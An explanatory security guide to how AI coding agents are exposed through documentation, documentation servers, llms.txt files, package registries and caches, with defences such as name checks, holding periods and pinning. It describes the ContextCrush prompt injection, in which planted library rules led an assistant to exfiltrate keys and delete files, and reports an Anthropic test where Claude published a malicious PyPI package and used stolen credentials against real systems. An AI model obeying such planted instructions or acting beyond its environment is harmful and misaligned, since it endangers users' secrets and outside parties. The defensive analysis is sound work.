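A vendor's documentation normally changes only when the vendor's staff write or approve the change. Some vendors keep the text in a public code repository, where outsiders can propose changes and an employee or maintainer accepts or rejects them. For these sites, the operator can look up who can approve changes and how carefully they have reviewed earlier ones.

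The company that hosts the documentation may also be able to change what visitors receive. Many vendors use the same hosting platform, so a flaw there can affect all of them. Until November 2025, a flaw in one such platform, Mintlify, allowed any customer's files to appear on any other customer's documentation site, which let an attacker insert a script under a trusted address (GCVE, 2025). *How we pwned X (Twitter), Vercel, Cursor, Discord, and hundreds of companies* describes how hackermondev and some friends found the flaw.

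They were concerned about human visitors, who could have had their credentials stolen by opening a single malicious link. The flaw did not let an attacker change the vendors' ordinary pages, so an agent would have been at risk only if something led it to such a link. Still, a filter that approved pages by domain name would have let the attacker's file through. The list should record the hosting platform next to the vendor, so that when a platform announces a flaw, the operator can quickly see which pages it affects.

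### Documentation servers and the ContextCrush flaw

Documentation servers allow more people to influence the text an agent reads. Context7's *Adding Libraries* states that anyone can add a public library by submitting the address of its code repository, even if they don't own the library. Context7 extracts explanations and examples from the repository and refreshes them automatically. If it finds little or no documentation, it generates examples from the source code instead. An agent may therefore receive text that none of the library's maintainers wrote or checked.

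Maintainers can take control of their library's Context7 entry by placing a file with a unique key in the repository to prove ownership, according to Context7's *Claiming Libraries*. They can also write rules, which Context7's *Library Owners* defines as best practices or guidelines for coding agents to follow when using the library. Context7 includes these rules in the documentation it sends to agents.

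In early 2026, researchers at Noma Labs found that Context7 passed library maintainers' rules to agents exactly as submitted. They named the flaw ContextCrush. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a new library and become its maintainer, so an attacker could send text to agents through a server that developers trusted, without breaking into anything.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes Noma's demonstration, in which a developer asked a coding assistant only for help with a library. The assistant requested documentation for the library, which had malicious rules. It then searched the machine for files containing passwords and keys, sent their contents to an outside repository, and deleted local files.

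Noma reported the flaw to Upstash on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work on it the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that included filtering the rules. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. The magazine also mentions more than 8 million downloads of the Context7 server, but an attacker would have reached only those users whose agents looked up the malicious library.

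A public vulnerability entry, or CVE, followed on 18 August, almost six months after the fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected, so anyone running the server should check their version, even though Upstash made its February changes to the platform. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates the flaw as medium, at 6.4 out of 10, whereas Infosecurity Magazine called it critical. They differ partly because the score is based on no damage to Context7 itself but severe damage to the systems connected to it, so the medium rating should not reassure people who run those systems.

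Context7 now has two automatic reviews. According to Context7's *Data Safety*, a classifier checks all public documentation before it is indexed, and Context7 leaves out anything flagged. Shannon's *Quality and Safety in Context7* describes this detection as a two-pass process, which is necessary because anyone can submit a repository or website. The second review, a filter added in February, covers the rules.

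Maintainers can still write rules, and a filter is more likely to catch a rule that tells an agent to send away passwords than one that recommends a weak security setting. An operator who connects an agent to a documentation server should therefore list not just the server but also the maintainers of each library the agent looks up, because they can give the agent instructions.

### Deciding which pages to deal with first

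Pages can rank differently on recurrence, ease of editing and the agent's abilities. The agent's abilities should usually count most because they determine how much harm an attack can do. They depend on the agent's permissions, not on the page's purpose. A coding agent that opens a Reddit thread to understand an error message has the same command-line access as when it reads the payment company's manual.

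Suppose the shop's owner uses a coding agent, which can edit files and run commands, and a research agent, which can only write reports. The owner calculates recurrence separately for each agent, using 20 of its recent tasks. The numbers in the table are invented, but the rules about who can edit follow those of the real services.

The Reddit thread comes second, even though the coding agent reads the payment company's installation page more than twice as often. Anyone can comment on the thread, but an attacker would have to get past the company's staff or its hosting platform to change the installation page. The Wikipedia article is as easy to edit as the thread and comes up more often, but it ranks last because the research agent cannot run anything. If the owner later gave that agent a command line, the article would move close to the top.

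| Order | Page | Recurrence | Who can change it, and who reviews the change | What the agent can do after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation server's entry for the payment library | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80 | The library's maintainers, while anyone can submit other libraries; automatic screening | Edit the shop's code and run commands |
| 2 | Reddit thread about a payment error | 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30 | Anyone can add a comment; volunteer moderators review it afterwards | Edit the shop's code and run commands |
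| 3 | Payment company's installation page | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 | The company's staff, who review each other's work, and the hosting platform | Edit the shop's code and run commands |
| 4 | Payment library's page on npm | 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45 | The publisher, by releasing a new version; no outside approval | Install the package, which can run its code |
| 5 | Wikipedia article on card payments | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 | Anyone; other editors review the change afterwards | Write a report |

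## Checking the package and domain names that documentation mentions

A genuine, unaltered page can still send an agent to an attacker through the package and domain names on it. The payment company's installation page came only third on the shop owner's list because an outsider would find it hard to change. But the page names a package to install and perhaps a domain to download a script from, and the company may not own those names.

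Documentation can end up with invalid package and domain names in ordinary ways. A company renames a package and forgets to update the instructions, or lets a domain expire after a rebrand. A writer mistypes a name or lists a package that the company planned but never published. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, points out that such defects have always existed and used to be harmless. A developer who tried to install a missing package got an error and looked for the right one. If someone else registers the missing package's name, though, the install command works and runs that person's code.

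People can fall for a malicious package or domain name too, but they are more likely to notice that it looks odd or closely resembles a familiar one. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) argues that agents make attacks with lookalike names worse because they install packages without a person looking at the name.

### The August 2026 study of llms.txt files

Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli startup, looked for unowned names in the files that websites publish for AI agents. They scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology firms and Fortune 500 companies. They found 8,265 files named llms.txt or llms-full.txt, a longer version that many sites also publish.

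Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that 120 of these files pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. That is about 1.5% of the files and, because each was on a different site, about 1.9% of the domains. Heaton adds that the 120 files contained 227 install commands.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the unowned packages spanned six registries, including PyPI and npm. Some of the domains had expired, and others were abandoned subdomains on hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify, where any customer can claim an available subdomain.

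The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, they received a response from a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation. These records showed that coding agents were involved, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

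Reports disagree on some of the numbers. Tom's Hardware puts the first response at four minutes after the packages went live, while Schneier and TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* say only that it came within an hour. Tom's Hardware also gives 8,565 files and 237 references to missing packages, instead of 8,265 files and 227 install commands. These differences have little effect on the result. The share of affected files is 1.4% or 1.5%, and even an hour leaves little time for a person to notice that a stranger has claimed a name.

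However, a quick response doesn't prove that an agent was responsible, because automated services also install new packages. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an example from one of Anthropic's own tests. Claude found a document in the test environment with instructions for developers to install a Python package that wasn't on PyPI. It registered the package's name on the real PyPI and uploaded malicious code. The package was live for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded it.

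One of them was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to test them for malware. The code stole the company's credentials, and Claude used them to reach more of the company's systems, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*. So an agent can find and claim an unowned name without a human attacker choosing it.

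The Pandex study's records of which programs ran are good evidence that agents installed some of the packages. But Schneier does not report how many of the few dozen responses came from agents, or how many agents read the same files and installed nothing, so the results don't give a success rate. The records also don't show which page an agent had read before it ran the install command.

The experiment didn't require breaking into a website, and Heaton sums it up as "Nobody attacked anything". But Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers also found one case in which someone had already used the trick with real malware.

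One of the researchers' examples is Clerk, which sells sign-in software for websites. Clerk's own instruction file contained an install command for a package that did not exist. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, may concern the same package name. It lists an npm package called clerk-next-fix-auth-protection as malicious and was published on 24 July, about a month before news of the study.

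The package had no working features. When installed, it sent out the user's name, the machine's name, the current folder and the time. Mondoo, a security company, lists it as a reconnaissance probe, but the entry does not establish who published it. A researcher's experiment could look much the same, so the entry is weak evidence of a criminal attack.

Hertz distinguishes the problem from prompt injection because the company's staff can write the instruction in good faith, and it becomes dangerous only after a stranger claims the name. Aker and Banks, who discussed the study on the podcast *AI Security Ops*, treat it as a form of indirect prompt injection. The distinction matters to defenders because a filter that searches pages for malicious instructions will not flag a normal install command on the vendor's own site.

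### How rarely anyone reads llms.txt files

Two months before the Pandex study, the marketing software company Ahrefs published evidence that almost nobody reads llms.txt files. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, examined traffic to 137,210 domains that use Ahrefs' analytics service. About 38,000 of them (28%) published an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. Common Crawl cites a smaller study in which Semrush, another marketing software company, monitored one site's logs for two months and saw no visits from the main crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity.

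The two studies looked at different kinds of site, which helps explain why the researchers received a response within an hour even though the files have so few readers. Most llms.txt files belong to sites that offer nothing for a coding agent to install, such as those of restaurants or hairdressers, so an agent has little reason to read them. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* analysed 584,107 files and found that software had generated 68.3% of them from templates. The website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%.

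An agent has much more reason to read the llms.txt file of a company whose API it is using. *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt* (2026) found the file on 7,588 of the 26,886 API providers' sites that responded, also about 28%. Hertz and colleagues scanned large technology firms, which are more likely to publish developer documentation than the average Ahrefs customer.

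Linehan observed no AI tool requesting an llms.txt file that did not exist, and concludes that these tools fetch the file when a link, an index or a user's instruction leads them to it. A company that directs agents to its file, as Stripe has done, can therefore expect more agents to read it than a company that only publishes the file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was one of the most frequent AI visitors to the files that received requests.

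Linehan counted requests only for llms.txt, not for llms-full.txt or ordinary documentation pages. All three may contain the same install command, so some agents in the Pandex study could have found the unowned name in one of the other two. If so, an operator who blocks llms.txt files would still be at risk.

A few dozen installations can also come from a small number of readers. AI agents and the services that support them made only about 2,300 requests in May to the 38,000 llms.txt files on the Ahrefs sites, but one installation on a developer's machine can be enough to expose a company's access keys. Most llms.txt files are little cause for worry because they get so few requests, but the few that a particular coding agent uses could still be a risk. The agent's logs will show which files those are.

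### Names that language models invent

An agent can also request an unowned package it has never read about, because language models sometimes invent plausible package names, which slopsquatting exploits. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., USENIX Security 2025) examined 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models. On average, the share of named packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names in total.

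An invented name is most useful to an attacker if it keeps coming up. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% appeared every time. An attacker could therefore find likely names by questioning a model and recording its answers.

The models in that study are several generations old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Agents can also look up a package before installing it, which the models in the study could not do. But checking the documentation may not help if its author had a language model write the page and did not check the result. TechRadar lists invented documentation among the reasons for the unowned names in the Pandex study. Banks suspects that many companies simply ask a model to write their llms.txt file. Aker notes that the reports do not explain how the names got there, so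 the share that models invented is unknown.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the same trick with domains "phantom squatting". In one of its scenarios, a coding assistant produces a believable but unregistered address for a company's benefits portal. For the online shop, the equivalent would be a false address for the payment company's test service. Whoever registered that address could receive the shop's payment key as soon as the agent tried to connect, without the agent installing anything.

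### Checks for the agent's operator

The operator can have the software around the model check each new name just before the agent installs a package or connects to a domain. The package in the Anthropic incident appeared and disappeared in about an hour, so a check from last week may be out of date. The check should also cover names that came from the model's memory, because the install command looks the same wherever the agent got the name.

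The simplest check is whether the name exists in the registry that the command uses. If it doesn't, the software should block the command and alert a person. The agent should not be allowed to try a similar name, because it might choose a lookalike. A missing name may also belong to one of the company's internal packages. If so, the operator needs to make sure the installer uses the private registry, to prevent dependency confusion.

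The fact that a package or domain exists does not show who owns it. An attacker may have published the package, and the domain may be registered but unused. About 2.5% of the llms.txt files in Common Crawl's collection came from such parked domains, so a working llms.txt file does not prove that a real company is behind the address.

If a name exists, the operator can then check who controls it. For a package, the operator can compare the account that publishes it with the account that publishes the vendor's other packages. This will expose many lookalikes, but it will also raise false alarms, because volunteers publish many genuine packages for other companies' services. Domain owners often hide their identity in the public registration records, so for a domain it may be more useful to check whether the vendor's main website links to it.

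The age of a name is most informative when compared with the age of the documentation. Suppose the shop's agent wants to install a package that first appeared nine days ago, but a copy of the payment company's page archived last year contains the same install command. The company cannot have been referring to this package when it wrote the page, unless it chose the name in advance and published the package late. Either way, somebody should ask the company before the agent installs anything.

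A waiting period strengthens the age check. Willison (2026) recommends waiting a few days before using new package releases, in the hope that someone else will spot an attack first. This works best for popular packages, which many people examine. If a name appears only in one company's documentation, few others may look at it, and an attacker can wait until the period ends.

A domain's age can also be misleading. A domain that an attacker buys from its owner keeps its old registration date, as polyfill.io did. For an abandoned subdomain on a hosting service, the public record shows the age of the hosting service's domain, not when the current customer claimed the subdomain.

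Finally, the operator can check whether the vendor's own code repository confirms the name. The best evidence is the package's source code, together with the file that declares its name. A mention in the repository's documentation is weaker evidence because the mistake may have started there. A link from the package's page to the repository proves very little, since a publisher can usually enter any address there. If the vendor has no public repository, the operator can look for a list of its official packages elsewhere or ask the vendor.

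The checks cover different cases, and none of them detects everything:

| What is behind the name | Does it exist? | Who publishes it? | How old is it? | Does the vendor's repository confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has registered it | Detects it | Does not apply | Does not apply | May repeat the mistake |
| An outsider claimed it after the vendor named it | Misses it | Usually detects it | Detects it if the date of the documentation is known | Detects it if the operator looks for source code |
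| A lookalike of a genuine package | Misses it | Usually detects it | Detects it only if it is new | Usually detects it |
| The vendor's expired domain, now under a new owner | Misses it | Often inconclusive | Detects it if the registration date is new | Misses it if old links remain |
| A genuine package after an attacker takes over the publisher's account | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, though a waiting period may help | Misses it |

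When an agent asks a person to approve an installation, the request should include the package's publisher and the date of its first release, so that the person has something to judge. Heaton recommends that agents ask for approval before they install anything, and calls this "the single control that closes the path", which is too optimistic if the person sees only the command. Hertz warns that the people who supervise agents trust vendors' documentation as readily as the agents do. Packages that already passed the checks can skip approval, which keeps requests few enough for people to read.

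### Checks for the site's owner

A site's owner can remove a bad name from the documentation for every agent at once. The owner first lists every install command and domain in the site's llms.txt and llms-full.txt files and its ordinary documentation, then confirms that each name exists and belongs to the company or to the outside supplier it meant to recommend. Heaton estimates that this takes ten minutes for the llms.txt files. A large company with thousands of pages will need a program to collect the names and a person to decide who should own them.

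When the owner finds an unowned name, it should delete the name from the page and, where the registry allows it, register the name as well. Other sites, documentation servers and agents' caches may hold copies of the old text, and agents that read those copies will still be directed to the name. Ideally, the owner would register a package name with a placeholder that installs nothing and refers people to the right package. It should keep renewing old domains for as long as anyone might follow a link to them. Registering every possible lookalike is impractical, so this approach suits names that have appeared in the documentation.

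If the name belongs to an outside supplier, the company may be unable to register it. In that case, it can only correct its own page and alert the supplier. Linehan advises site owners to link only to resources they control. Few documentation sites could follow that strictly, because most software depends on other people's packages, but the rule is sensible for domains from which an agent might download and run a script.

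Linehan also suggests treating llms.txt like code, with a record of every version, limits on who can edit it and an alert for unauthorised changes. Such controls seem to be rare. *The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) audited 736 hosting and infrastructure companies and found the file on 110 of their domains, none of which had a control that would detect a change. Companies should also review any llms.txt file that a website builder or plugin generates, since they may not know they publish it.

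A domain can expire without any edit to the page that mentions it, so an alert for edits would miss the change. The documentation's owner therefore has to repeat the ownership check on a schedule as well as whenever the documentation changes. The owner cannot correct a bad name in someone else's tutorial or forum post, and an operator usually cannot tell when a vendor last checked its pages.

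## Reading stored copies instead of live pages

An operator can control how soon a change to someone else's page reaches the agent, usually by having the agent read cached copies of pages. OpenAI and Amazon maintain large caches of web pages for this purpose, and some agents use them by default.

### Search modes in OpenAI's products

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has four settings for web search, including disabled, cached and live. Disabled mode removes the search tool. Cached mode gives the agent stored results from an index that OpenAI maintains. Live mode gives it current pages from anywhere on the web.

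Indexed mode, which OpenAI added on 22 June 2026, is a compromise between cached and live modes. According to Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search*, searches run live, but the agent can open only addresses that OpenAI's servers approve. Users cannot approve addresses themselves. The extracts in the search results are still live, so attackers could still use them to influence the agent. Zhang and colleagues changed agents' reports by adding only about 13 words to such an extract.

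Codex used cached mode by default in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Config basics*, and still did in June, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. However, it switches to live search by default when the user gives it full access to the machine, so the agent with the widest permissions reads the least controlled pages unless the user also changes the search mode. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a stricter rule for the company's own employees, which allows only cached search and which they cannot override.

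Developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's models get the opposite default. OpenAI's *Web search* guide for the Responses API, one of its developer interfaces, listed live access as the default in November 2026. Developers can switch to stored results, but an older preview version of the search tool ignores that setting and still fetches live pages. OpenAI's *Web search* guide for the newer Agents API listed the same default in September. On Amazon's Bedrock service, by contrast, live access requires a separate permission, which AWS says its standard full-access policy does not include.

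ChatGPT's offline web search restricts it to pages OpenAI has stored and is available to certain organisations, such as schools, healthcare providers and government bodies. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a wider set of restrictions that also turns off features such as Deep Research and file downloads. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to individual users in June.

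| Product and setting | Where search results come from | Which pages the agent can open | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, disabled | No search | None through the search tool | If the user chooses it |
| Codex, cached | OpenAI's index | Stored copies | By default, as of June 2026 |
| Codex, indexed | The live web | Addresses that OpenAI approves | If the user chooses it |
| Codex, live | The live web | Any | By default with full access to the machine |
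| ChatGPT, offline web search | OpenAI's index | Stored copies | In eligible organisations |
| ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode | OpenAI's index | Stored copies | If the user or an administrator turns it on |
| Responses API | The live web | Any | By default, as of November 2026 |

### Why OpenAI caches pages, and why some developers object

OpenAI says Codex uses stored results by default because they reduce exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary live pages, but that users should still treat the results as untrusted. Vaughan describes the stored pages as sanitised, but neither of the OpenAI pages that explain the default mentions sanitising. An operator should assume that a stored page contains whatever the live page contained when OpenAI copied it.

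Lockdown Mode uses the cache mainly to prevent data leaks. A deceived agent can leak a secret by opening a web address that contains it, because the site's owner receives the full address. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), no live requests leave OpenAI's network during cached browsing. This blocks the leak even if the agent has read a malicious page, but the page's contents may still be false.

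Cached mode in Codex covers only the search tool. Commands that Codex runs have no network access by default, but if the user enables network access, a command can download a live page regardless of the search mode. An operator who relies on cached search therefore has to restrict the agent's other routes to the web, including any documentation servers.

The main complaint about cached search is that results go out of date without warning. Firecrawl, which sells a competing search tool, objects that neither the user nor the model can see how old a result is. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* that results may not show when a page was copied, and that it does not guarantee when any particular address will be refreshed.

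An old copy of the payment company's documentation might lead the online shop's agent to use a function that the company has since removed. The tests would probably catch that mistake, but they are less likely to catch an unsafe setting that the company has since corrected. The operator also can't assume that a poisoned copy will disappear soon after the company repairs the live page.

### Two compromises that lasted for hours

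How much a cache helps depends partly on how long an attack lasts. In 2026, two attacks on software that many developers install ended within a day.

On 31 March, attackers published two malicious versions of axios on npm. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, estimates that the library is downloaded up to 100 million times a week. The attackers had got the login details for the npm account by taking over the lead maintainer's computer. According to the maintainer, quoted in Openwall (2026), the deception that led to the takeover involved impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting.

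The new versions also installed a second package, plain-crypto-js, which carried the malicious code. Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome* reports that an automated scanner from the security company Socket flagged plain-crypto-js within six minutes of its publication. The bad versions of axios still appeared about fifteen minutes later and stayed on npm for 2 hours and 54 minutes.

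The second attack targeted users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. On 29 October, attackers put a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. Cursor's *Security notice* lists the attack as lasting from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time (just over 11 hours) and estimates that it affected at most 5,000 users.

The extension sent details of the machine to the attackers and tried to give them lasting remote access. The remote access failed on most machines because of errors in the code and missing administrator rights. After discovering the attack, Cursor removed the extension, temporarily closed the whole marketplace and had the attackers' server taken offline. It warned that uninstalling the extension might not remove everything it had added.

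The English notice names only version 2.1.313, but Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese edition, also lists 2.1.312. Anyone checking old machines should look for both.

### How a cache changes the risk

In this hypothetical example, an attacker poisons a documentation page for 11 hours, the duration of the Cursor attack, before the owner repairs it. The shop's agent reads a cached copy, which the software around the model replaces once a week, or every 168 hours.

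If the attack could begin at any point in the week, the chance that a refresh falls within the 11 hours is:

> 11 ÷ 168 ≈ 0.065, or 6.5%

In the other 93.5% of cases, the poisoned text never enters the cache. But if a refresh does pick it up, the agent has the bad copy for a full week, most of it after the owner has repaired the live page. The expected poisoned time is the chance of picking up the bad copy multiplied by the time it stays in use:

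> (11 ÷ 168) × 168 hours = 11 hours

An agent that reads the live page also faces 11 poisoned hours. Changing the refresh schedule doesn't change this average. With a daily refresh, the chance of storing the poisoned page rises to 11 ÷ 24, or about 46%, and the bad copy lasts 24 hours, so the average exposure is still 11 hours. Caching alone makes exposure less frequent but longer, and doesn't reduce the average.

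Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the agent reads the page and what the planted text does. Suppose the agent reads the page once an hour. If it reads the live page, it will receive the poisoned text about 11 times. With the weekly cache, it has a 6.5% chance of receiving the text 168 times and otherwise never receives it.

If one poisoned reading is enough to make the agent give away the shop's payment key, the other 167 add little harm, and the cache cuts the chance of losing the key from near certainty to 6.5%. If the page instead contains a false statement that spoils a new piece of work at each reading, the average number of poisoned readings matters more, and the cache does not reduce it. An agent that opens the page only once during the week does not benefit from the cache in either case, because its chance of exposure is 6.5% with or without it.

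### Holding a new copy before the agent reads it

To reduce the average, the operator can hold each new copy for a set period while the agent keeps using the old one. The software then fetches the page again and compares it with the held copy. If they match and nobody has reported a problem, the new copy goes into use. If the owner has reverted the change, or someone has reported it, the software discards the held copy.

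In the illustration, a 24-hour hold reduces the poisoned time to zero, because the owner always repairs the page before the second fetch. Without that fetch or a report, the software would release the poisoned copy a day late and the agent would still read it for a week.

A hold also shortens the effect of longer attacks. If the page stays poisoned for 36 hours, the bad copy passes the check only if the software picked it up in the first 12 hours. The chance of that is 12 ÷ 168, or about 7.1%, and the expected poisoned time is 12 hours instead of 36. In general:

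> expected poisoned time = duration of the attack − holding period

If the holding period is longer than the attack, the result is zero.

The operator can also recheck the source after a copy has gone into use. Suppose the software skips the hold but fetches the page again 24 hours after each refresh, and returns to the previous copy if the new text is no longer there. The poisoned copy then stays in use for one day instead of seven, which lowers the expected time to about 1.6 hours.

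| How the agent reads the page | Chance that the poisoned text becomes available to the agent | How long it stays available | Expected poisoned time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 100% | 11 hours | 11 hours |
| Cache, refreshed weekly | 6.5% | 168 hours | 11 hours |
| Weekly cache, rechecked a day after each refresh | 6.5% | 24 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Weekly cache, with each new copy held for a day and then rechecked | 0% | None | 0 hours |

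These figures depend on someone noticing the attack and fixing the page. The script on the Polish regulator's website went unnoticed for almost four months, so a hold of a day or even a month would have let it through. The holding period should be longer for a page with few readers, and for some pages no practical period will be long enough.

Holding also works badly for pages that change often. If the owner edits a page every day, the second fetch would never match the first, so the agent would keep using an old copy until a person reviewed a newer one. If the agent has never visited a page, it has no old copy to use, and the operator must either make it wait or accept the risk of reading the live page.

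An operator can't impose any of this on OpenAI's index. Setting a holding period requires a cache that the operator controls, and for most operators such a cache is practical only for the pages near the top of their list.

### Minimum ages for packages

Package managers, the programs that install packages from a registry, can apply a similar delay automatically. One of them, pnpm, added a minimum-age setting for JavaScript packages in September 2025, and npm, Yarn and Bun have comparable settings. The package manager checks when each version came out and installs the newest one that is old enough. It should apply the same rule to any other packages that the first one requires, since the malicious code in the axios attack was in one of those.

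With a minimum age of one day, an agent that asked for the latest axios on 31 March would have received the previous, clean version. By the time the malicious versions were old enough, npm had removed them. Removal from the registry replaces the second fetch, because a package manager can't install a version that no longer exists.

A day's wait would also have avoided the malicious Python package from Anthropic's test, which was on PyPI for about an hour. But the crossenv package stayed on npm for 13 days, so a one-week wait would have protected people only during the first half of the attack, and a two-week wait during all of it.

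In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, security engineer William Woodruff (2025) compared how long ten supply-chain attacks lasted. Eight were caught in less than a week. Woodruff concluded that waiting 7 days before using a new release would have kept most of the ten from reaching users, and waiting 14 days would have stopped all but one. The sample is small and includes only attacks that were discovered. Attacks that stay hidden for a year are less likely to be on such a list, so a short wait would probably stop a smaller share of all attacks.

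Some attacks can be discovered even if everyone waits to install new packages. In the axios case, the first alarm came from a scanner that examines new packages as soon as they appear. The six-minute warning was of little use to people who had already installed the package, but a delay gives npm time to act on such a warning. If everyone waits, though, attacks that scanners miss and only a victim would notice may go undiscovered.

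The minimum age should be outside the agent's control. An agent whose installation fails might otherwise override the setting to complete its task, or download the package directly from another address.

### What waiting costs

A delay holds back security fixes along with attacks. When a library's maintainers announce a serious flaw and release a fix, a 7-day minimum age keeps the flawed version in use for another week, after attackers have read the announcement. The operator needs a quick way to make exceptions, and a person should confirm each one in the vendor's security notice or a vulnerability database. A release note that calls the new version an urgent fix is not enough, because an attacker who controls the publisher's account can write one. Documentation has the same problem, because the agent keeps reading an unsafe example after the vendor has corrected it.

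Attackers can wait too. According to the security company SOCRadar, the attackers behind plain-crypto-js published a clean version about 18 hours before the malicious one to make the package look more credible. A check on the package's age would have counted from the clean version, so it is better to check the age of each version, which resets with every release. Neither check would have stopped an attacker as patient as the new owner of polyfill.io, who waited about four months. Waiting a week may help users little if a package's malicious code does nothing visible for its first month.

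A shared index can expose all its users to the same poisoned page. Suppose 1,000 operators each refresh their own weekly cache at different times. An 11-hour attack would reach about 65 of them. If all 1,000 instead use one index refreshed weekly, there is a 6.5% chance that the attack reaches all of them, and otherwise it reaches none. The average is the same, but the worst case is much worse, and there are fewer independent copies to compare the text against. However, the company that runs the index can remove the bad copy for everyone at once.

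### Keeping the copy that the agent read

Holding and rechecking can both fail if a website uses cloaking. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how a website could recognise an AI agent from technical characteristics of its browser and connection, then send it a different page from the one people see.

Cloaking can also defeat the check at the end of a holding period. If the same software makes both fetches from the same network, the website may send it the same poisoned page twice, and the two versions will match. The second fetch should therefore use an ordinary browser on a different network.

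An agent that reads a cached page sees the version the website sent to the program that made the copy. The website may have sent that program a clean page when it would have sent a live agent the poisoned one, in which case the cache protects the agent by luck. The cache can also hold a poisoned copy, which the agent reads while the live page looks clean to everyone else.

A page's reviewer therefore has to examine the exact bytes that the agent receives. Most simply, software outside the agent can fetch the page once and store it, then give the same file to the reviewer and, after approval, to the agent. If that software converts the page to plain text first, it should store the converted text too, because conversion can expose material that a browser hides.

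OpenAI's hosted search makes such a review difficult. The Responses API can list every URL the model consulted, but the list doesn't preserve the pages' text, which may have changed by the time anyone looks.

The axios attack shows that packages need the same precaution. According to the United Nations University (UNU), anyone who inspected the installed copy of plain-crypto-js afterwards would have found a clean package description and no sign that the package had ever run malicious code. An operator who had saved the original download could still have examined what was installed.

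Stored agent data needs its own protection. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the attackers first obtained an access key held by Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for Cursor. The key opened an archive of past coding-agent sessions, some of which still contained passwords and access keys that the attackers used to get further into Cursor's systems. Operators should keep saved pages separate from full session records, remove secrets from those records before storing them, and delete them when they are no longer needed.

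## Pinning pages and packages to reviewed versions

Unlike a holding period, pinning works even if nobody discovers the attack, because the agent keeps the reviewed version until a person approves a newer one. For example, a website that had saved its own copy of the polyfill.io script before Funnull bought the domain would have kept using the harmless version throughout the attack.

### How a pin works

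Suppose the shop's owner wants to pin the payment company's installation page. The work has five steps:

1. Choose a version, usually the current one, and have software outside the agent save it.
2. Review the saved file, including any text that a browser would hide.
3. Compute the file's hash and record it with the reviewer's name and the date.
4. Compute the hash again whenever the agent asks for the page, and refuse to supply the file if the result differs from the recorded one.
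5. When the company changes its page, review the difference between the old and new text before replacing the saved file and its hash.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's content. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. An altered file has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ (1 in 10⁷⁷) chance of matching the original's hash, so nobody will find a match by trial and error.

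A matching hash proves that the agent is getting the file somebody pinned, but it isn't evidence that the file is safe or that anyone read it carefully. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the list of hashes, because it could then approve its own updates.

### What version numbers, tags and hashes guarantee

Publishers choose their own version numbers, and the registry's rules determine whether a number always refers to the same package. npm doesn't let publishers reuse a number, so a request for one exact version should always return the same package. But many projects ask for a range of versions. The software vendor Molecule AI warns that a caret (^) before a version number lets npm install any later compatible release, including a malicious one published after the project's last audit.

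A tag in a code repository is a label, such as "v4", that points to a commit, which is a saved state of the repository. Anyone with sufficient permissions can point a tag at a different commit. Many maintainers do this so that users of "v4" automatically get each new minor release.

Each Git commit has an identifier, a 40-character hash that covers the files and their history. An attacker would need to create a second commit with the same hash to substitute different code under an existing identifier. GitHub's documentation for its code-scanning tool therefore recommends pinning to the full identifier.

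| What the project records | What the agent gets later | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| A branch, such as "main" | The newest commit on the branch | Anyone who can edit the branch |
| A range of versions | Usually the newest version in the range | The package's publisher |
| A tag, such as "v4" or "v4.1.1" | The commit that the tag points to at that moment | Anyone who can move the repository's tags |
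| An exact version number on npm | The same package | Only npm itself |
| A content hash | The same content, or an error | Nobody, if the software checks the hash |

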